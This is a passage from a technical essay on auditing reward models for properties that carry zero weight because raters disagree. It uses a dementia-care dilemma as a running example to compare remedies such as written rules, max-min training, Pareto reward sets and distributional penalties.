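The comparison overstates the components' accuracy because Luo and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results. But chance can't explain the whole difference. With just over 80 test pairs, the best of 100 heads with random outputs would typically reach about 65%, even if the researchers reversed any head that scored below 50%. As with the simulated raters discussed earlier, accuracy near 50% also doesn't prove a weight of zero, since a head could score user-friendly answers higher on some questions and lower on others.

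This method can find properties whose effects cancel out across raters. If half the raters choose the verdict and half reject it, the differences point in opposite directions and average to zero, so an ordinary reward model learns nothing from them. Their variance remains large, however, so a principal component can pick up the property.

For the same reason, the components describe how the answers vary but reveal little about what raters want. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses a difference without changing its square, so shuffling the raters' choices would leave the components nearly the same. If the reward head ignores a component, the raters may have opposing preferences about it, but they could just as easily all be indifferent to it.

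#### Asking a judge directly

If the reward comes from a language model that judges answers in words, the auditor may not need to inspect its internal state. She can ask it which of two answers gives a clearer verdict, then separately ask which is better. Cao and colleagues used replies like these to estimate how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable across different halves of the data, with reliabilities of at least 0.91, but differed considerably between judges. A judge ignores verdicts, in the sense used here, if it reliably recognises them but gives them no weight. Because these weights are estimated from ordinary pairs of answers, they can also include the effects of correlated attributes.

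### Testing the audit on a planted split

All these tests can fail, so an auditor who reports that a property has no weight should know how often her method gets that right. She could find out by training reward models on data in which raters split by a known amount. Reber and colleagues did something similar when they planted typos to check an estimate that should have been zero. Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one dimension of quality deliberately missing from its evaluation, to see whether his software can predict the resulting failure, but he has not run the experiment. Several researchers have trained reward models on simulated raters with opposing preferences, mainly to test new training methods. Nobody appears to have used such a split to test an audit, so the following design is an untested proposal.

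The auditor adds a few thousand minimal pairs on verdicts to an ordinary preference dataset and simulates the raters' choices on them. She trains a small reward model on each version of the data:

| Planted preferences | Expected average gap | Expected spread across questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of raters at +2, 50% at −2 | 0 | Same as harmless rewordings |
| All raters indifferent | 0 | Same as harmless rewordings |
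| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 0.31 | Same as harmless rewordings |
| 90% at +2 on medical questions, 90% at −2 on family questions | 0, from +1.4 and −1.4 | Much larger |
| No pairs that differ in giving a verdict | Unknown | Unknown |

A colleague who doesn't know which data produced which model then carries out the audit. The ordinary dataset must not contain many other pairs whose responses differ in whether they give a verdict, or the real raters' preferences will alter the planted weight. Each version also needs several training runs with different random starting points, because the trained network may not reach the expected gap even if the audit works perfectly. To distinguish a training failure from an audit failure, the auditor can score a large reserved set of carefully written pairs and use the result as the correct answer.

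If the audit gives the right answer for all 20 of 20 models, she can be 95% confident that its success rate on similar models is above 86%. She should also plant some weak preferences, such as weights of 0.1 and 0.2, to find the smallest effect the audit can detect. Simulated raters are more predictable than real ones, so passing this test doesn't guarantee that the audit will work on real data, but an audit that fails it is unlikely to do better there.

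The same models could also help answer whether pooled training makes a contested property harder to recover, which the experiment by Barreto and colleagues left open. The auditor would compare probes on a model trained with the even split and on one whose raters all wanted verdicts. If the probe worked much worse on the first model, cancellation would have affected that model's internal state as well as its score.

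### Joining the score to the rater data

The first two rows of the table have the same expected scores. Probes may not distinguish them either, since a model can represent verdicts in both cases. An auditor can therefore attribute a flat score to disagreement only with other evidence that the raters disagreed.

If the raters are identified, she can use their estimated weights on verdicts to predict the pooled weight their preferences should have produced. Raters who supplied more of the training comparisons should count for more. She then compares this prediction with the average gap on the minimal pairs.

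| Raters | Reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, with a predicted weight near zero | Flat on every type of question tested | Cancellation |
| Opposed, with a predicted weight near zero | Clear preference | Leaning from pretraining or a correlated property |
| Opposed | Opposite preferences on different types of question | Different raters supplied different types of question |
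| Mostly on one side | Flat | Too few contrasting pairs in training, or a model that can't represent the property |
| Indifferent | Flat | The score matches the raters |
| Preferences unknown | Flat | Undetermined |

Both halves of the comparison must concern the same property on the same kind of question. Otherwise, the auditor could easily find two zeros with different causes. The safest approach is to show some of the scored minimal pairs to people from the original rater pool, then show them some of those pairs again a few days later. If the data is anonymous, tie buttons, strength ratings or choices among three answers can provide evidence that raters have opposing preferences.

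For the dementia question, the auditor might find that half the raters pick the verdict, half pick the open ending, and most raters make the same choice again three days later. If the reward model scores the two endings equally across many questions, and its training data contained plenty of such pairs, the most likely explanation is that the raters' opposing preferences cancelled out.

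## Deciding what to do about an ignored property

After an auditor traces a flat score to disagreement among raters, somebody has to decide whether to change the score. If half the raters want a verdict on the dementia question and half object to one, a weight of zero may be fair, but it may also be an accident that leaves some people worse off.

### The case for leaving it alone

When people are evenly divided over a property and both sides have reasonable grounds, giving it any nonzero weight favours one group over another of the same size. A developer who does so needs a better reason than sharing the favoured group's taste.

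Pooled training can also favour compromise, because answers that most raters find acceptable score well under the Borda count. Suppose a third answer tells the daughter that many families change the subject and that she wouldn't be wrong to do so, then leaves the choice to her. Raters who want a verdict value the verdict at 1 and the open ending at −1, the other raters reverse those values, and everyone values the third answer at 0.5. The third answer is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others 60% of the time.

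Such answers are also better under some theories of welfare. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two answers have the same total value, but the first ranks higher under Nash welfare, which multiplies the values instead of adding them.

A developer could instead give more weight to strong preferences. This would help the low-income students in the admissions example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also note that raters can already gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Giving more weight to preferences that raters say are strong would probably make that easier.

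But an answer can win merely because it is mild. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equal groups choose between summaries. One group values a long summary at 4, another values a short one at 4, and the third values both at 0. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The long and short summaries each have a higher average value, 1.33, but the medium one narrowly wins the Borda count.

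They found something similar in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The option that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each political group, and modestly changing how often each option was compared produced a different winner. Such changes could alter the ranking for 20% of 1,519 survey questions. A compromise is hard to defend as fair if a different sample of candidate answers would have produced a different one.

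### The case for changing it

Even when the reward model scores verdicts neutrally, earlier training and other rewards still determine how often the language model gives one, so the output isn't necessarily neutral. A developer who leaves the weight at zero accepts that frequency and should measure it before calling the result fair.

Votes can also count equally when the raters' stakes are unequal. In the painkiller example, the majority's faint dislike of the warning cancelled out the strong need of people who took the interacting drug. Reading the warning would have taken the majority a few seconds, but without it the others could be poisoned. A weight in log-odds measures how reliably a rater picks an answer, which can be a poor guide to how much the answer affects her.

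Finally, some disputed questions have better and worse answers. Raters may disagree about whether repeated reminders of a death distress people with dementia, but that is a question of evidence. The LessWrong forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* criticises the habit of presenting both sides and recommends that models separate factual claims from value judgements. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and proposes a floor of non-negotiable objectives, which it admits would rule out a vast array of preferences that people actually have.

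A developer that sets a floor could present its own opinions as the better answers. The argument for a floor is still convincing when there is good evidence for one side, or when moral agreement is very broad, as with slavery. It is much less convincing for the dementia question, where informed and caring people disagree.

The case for leaving an ignored property's weight unchanged is strongest for tone, format and humour, where a poor match does little harm and the user can ask for something else. It is fairly strong for moral verdicts about a user's own life. It is weak for warnings, refusals that affect someone's safety, and disputes about facts. It is also weak when an answer affects people or animals outside the rater pool, because an even split among raters is not evidence about their interests. For religious comfort or sexual content, the right answer depends on who is asking, so any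 single weight would be wrong for many users.

### Writing a rule

A developer can write a rule for the property and reward answers that follow it. Because the ratings favor neither side, a small change to the reward is enough. If the reference model gives a verdict 30% of the time and β is 0.1, subtracting 0.2 points for a verdict lowers the frequency to about 5.5%.

The developer can also change the ratings. When Movva and colleagues reversed votes against refusals to make a reward model safer, its accuracy on other tests, including mathematics and instruction following, changed by no more than the margin of error. Reversing votes takes little effort, but it replaces the raters' choices with the developer's, so the developer should keep a record of the original votes.

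OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company's models followed its written rules significantly better than its best system from the previous May, but still had considerable room for improvement. It attributes most of the gain to better training rather than to changes in the rules. A written rule therefore doesn't guarantee the behaviour, so the auditor has to test for it.

The main advantage of a rule is that people can read it and object, as OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues. The main drawback is that a few people decide for everyone. Public consultation reduces this problem without removing it. After asking more than 1,000 people about its rules, OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, deferred others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

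### Letting the user or the context decide

A rule can also let the user decide. Thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which means a user can ask for something else. A daughter who writes "just tell me what you would do" would then get a verdict. The reward model can learn this only if the training questions include such requests and raters respect them.

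Another method is to infer what each user wants from her earlier choices. Movva and colleagues did this for the choice between prose and lists, which seemed harmless to personalise. Their measure of how well the model predicted a rater's other choices rose by at most 1.1 percentage points. When they used only a few conversations, choosing those that differed most in the property gave larger gains.

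Halpern and colleagues deliberately left political properties alone. They also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. As an alternative for contested subjects, they describe showing several answers side by side. That suits a question about tax policy better than one from a distressed daughter, who may not want to choose between replies.

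Most users never state a preference, so the developer still has to choose a default. OpenAI acknowledges that defaults are powerful even when people can change them.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

If raters fall into groups, a developer can train one reward model for each. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They then sorted the feedback into three clusters without using the group labels and trained a separate reward model on each. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The test used only 971 comparisons, and they did not train a language model against the rewards.

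Separate rewards preserve the disagreement, but a chatbot that doesn't know its user's group still needs one way to answer. One approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose again that one camp values a verdict at 1 and an open ending at −1, and the other camp the reverse. Pooled training would leave the share of answers with a verdict at the reference model's 30%. Unless β were above about 2.4, max-min training would raise that share to 50%, where both camps get the same average reward.

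The method works poorly for small groups. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which most raters liked positive film reviews and a minority liked concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority. With less data, its reward model was too inaccurate. They instead learn common features from all raters and only a few weights for each group, which raised the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

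Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the result of max-min training depends on where zero falls on each camp's scale, which the ratings can't determine. Only gaps between scores matter to the fit, so the ratings would fit just as well with ten points added to every score from the camp that dislikes verdicts. The other camp would then be the worst off whatever the language model did. Max-min training would therefore serve only that other camp, and at β = 0.5 the model would give a verdict 96% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem.

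*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes another rule, which requires the language model to reproduce each group's preferences in proportion to the group's size. With an even split, the model would again give a verdict about half the time. Both rules treat the camps equally on average, but two daughters with the same problem could get different answers by chance.

#### Pareto-optimal rewards

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, look for groups of raters without using group labels. They start with many candidate reward models and put the raters' choices in random order. They keep only the candidates that predict the first choice correctly, then test those on the second choice, and so on. If none of the remaining candidates predicts a choice correctly, they skip that choice. They repeat this with new random orders, make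 small random changes to the candidates that remain, and start again.

The process starts with a different choice each time, so it tends to keep some reward models that suit one camp and some that suit the other. A reward model is Pareto-optimal here if no other model predicts all the choices it does and at least one more. The search took under an hour on one graphics processor, because it changed only the last layer of an existing reward model.

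The output is a set of reward models, so the developer must still combine them or choose among them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives guarantees on how well a single language model serves many overlapping groups at once, if someone specifies the groups in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that methods such as personalisation and max-min training make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that not all of them are settled practice.

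### Penalising answers that divide raters

A developer can set each answer's training reward to the low end of the scores that a distributional reward model predicts, or to a low percentile of the scores from a set of reward models. Both approaches penalise answers that some raters probably dislike.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues repeated the earlier jailbreak test on HH-RLHF with their set of reward models. The jailbreak rate below is the share of prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs for which the answer that raters found more helpful scored higher.

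| Reward | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed score levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed score levels, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto set, mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| Pareto set, lowest 10% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

The cautious versions cut the jailbreak rate by between a fifth and a half compared with the single score, and lost about two points of helpfulness accuracy. The distributional models' own means did worse than the single score, so part of the cautious versions' improvement over those means only made up that difference.

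Caution was right for these prompts because the disputed answers were dangerous. It would be much harder to justify on the dementia question. In the earlier three-answer example, the verdict and the open ending had the same mean, but the verdict's standard deviation was 2.4 times as large. The 1st percentile of a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so comparing the answers at that percentile would easily favor the open ending, even though half the raters dislike it. The verdict is penalized only because the rival answers didn't include a verdict.

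Applying this penalty everywhere would also discourage frank sexual advice, religious comfort and probably jokes. The penalty is best limited to questions where a bad answer could do serious harm.

### Collecting better ratings

Some of the raters' apparent disagreement comes from unclear instructions or missing information about the user. Better ratings can remove that part, and can also show which side cares more. But if informed raters still split evenly and their preferences are equally strong, the property's average weight is zero even when those preferences are measured perfectly.

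Anonymous choices aren't enough to find the raters' average weight on a property, but Shirali and colleagues find that linking two choices by the same person lets the developer estimate how much raters differ and correct DPO approximately. The correction is zero when the average weight is zero, so it changes nothing when raters are evenly split.

For an exact result, they consider data in which one rater of each type judges every pair, and the types are equally common. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for each type's weight on a verdict. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a rater's odds of picking the verdict are e^d. Multiplying the odds for all types gives

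P(all pick the verdict) / P(all pick the open ending) = e^(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …)

The log-odds among unanimous pairs equal the sum of the weights, so dividing them by the number of types gives the average weight. A version of DPO that uses only unanimous pairs is consistent, meaning that it will find the right answer with enough data.

Keeping only unanimous pairs discards most of the data. Suppose the earlier example of a mild majority has five types of rater, four with a weight of +0.5 and one with −4.6. All five pick the verdict on 0.15% of pairs and the open ending on 2.01%. The log-odds of a unanimous verdict are therefore −2.6, and dividing by five gives −0.52, the correct average weight. But only 2.2% of pairs are unanimous, so the developer pays for about 230 ratings to get one usable pair.

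Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent method of a certain kind can also learn from the other 97.8%. Their proof covers methods that train the language model directly on the choices and use a pair only through the probabilities that the trained and reference models give its two answers. To be consistent, such a method must discard every pair on which the types disagree. A developer who wants to train directly must therefore either accept a biased result or discard a great many ratings, especially on the properties that divide people most.

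The unanimous-pair method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on choices from simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The method used more ratings than ordinary training because new simulated choices were drawn for each pair until all three types of rater agreed. With human raters, that could be very expensive.

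The solution is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the average to relabel the data. This uses all the ratings and is consistent, provided that the developer can identify the types and afford the extra models. Separate rewards are therefore more attractive than modified DPO when one side cares more than the other, as in the admissions example. They don't help with the dementia question if the two sides are equally strong, because the average is still zero. Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

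### The verdict on the dementia question

Suppose an audit finds that raters are evenly split over whether a response to a family dilemma should give a verdict, that they make the same choices when asked again a few days later, and that the reward model ignores whether a response gives one. The trained language model gives a verdict 42% of the time. What should the developer do?

The factual part is the easiest to decide. If good evidence shows that repeated reminders cause renewed distress, a written rule should require the answer to mention this risk, whether or not it also gives a verdict. The mother can't rate answers, and the rule protects her interests better than a vote would.

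Max-min training would make the verdict itself close to a coin toss, and penalising disagreement would suppress it for no good reason. Separate rewards would help only if the chatbot had information about which kind of answer this daughter wanted. Her question doesn't provide it, since the raters read the same words and still disagreed.

A better first step is to write the compromise answer described earlier and ask raters to compare it with the other two. If both camps find it nearly as good as their favourite, ordinary pooled training will reward it and the developer needn't overrule anyone. The developer can also add a rule that the chatbot should give its own view when a user clearly asks for one. If the compromise fails, leaving the weight at zero is defensible, but somebody should decide whether to accept the 42%.

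After any change, the auditor should score new minimal pairs with and without an explicit request for an opinion. If the rule has worked, a verdict will raise the score when the user asks for one and have little effect otherwise.

### What to put on record

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that a training objective is a rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not its designers acknowledge it. The paper suggests using concepts from voting theory to describe what such a system does. An audit record should therefore include the rule as well as the result. The entry below uses invented figures.

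| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Ends with a moral verdict instead of leaving the choice to the user |
| Questions | Family dilemmas about caring for a relative, with no explicit request for an opinion |
| Raters | 600 people, 20 minimal pairs each; age, religion and caring experience chosen as groupings before the analysis |
| Raters' weights | Mean 0.00 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.09), spread 1.0; no grouping separates the two sides |
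| Reward model | Average gap 0.01 on 1,000 minimal pairs (90% interval −0.01 to 0.03); spread 0.3, the same as for harmless rewordings |
| Language model | Verdict in 30% of answers before training and 42% after |
| Rule for combining raters | Pooled Bradley-Terry training on individual choices |
| People affected but not asked | Relatives with dementia |
| Decision | Test a compromise answer; give a view on request; otherwise leave the weight at zero |
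| Decided by | Name and role, date, reasons, and any objections |
| Next review | After a change of rater pool, reference model or β |

The entry for the language model matters because it shows how the decision affects users. The objections matter too, since a later reviewer may find that someone predicted a problem that has since appeared. If the developer considered a change and rejected it, the record should include the reason, whether principle, cost or lack of evidence. A rejection based on cost or lack of evidence would be open to review if a cheaper method or new evidence appeared.

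The person who signs the decision should have the authority to change the training. It shouldn't be the auditor, because she would later have to judge her own choice of remedy. She can still recommend a remedy, and the record should include her recommendation even if the developer decides against it.
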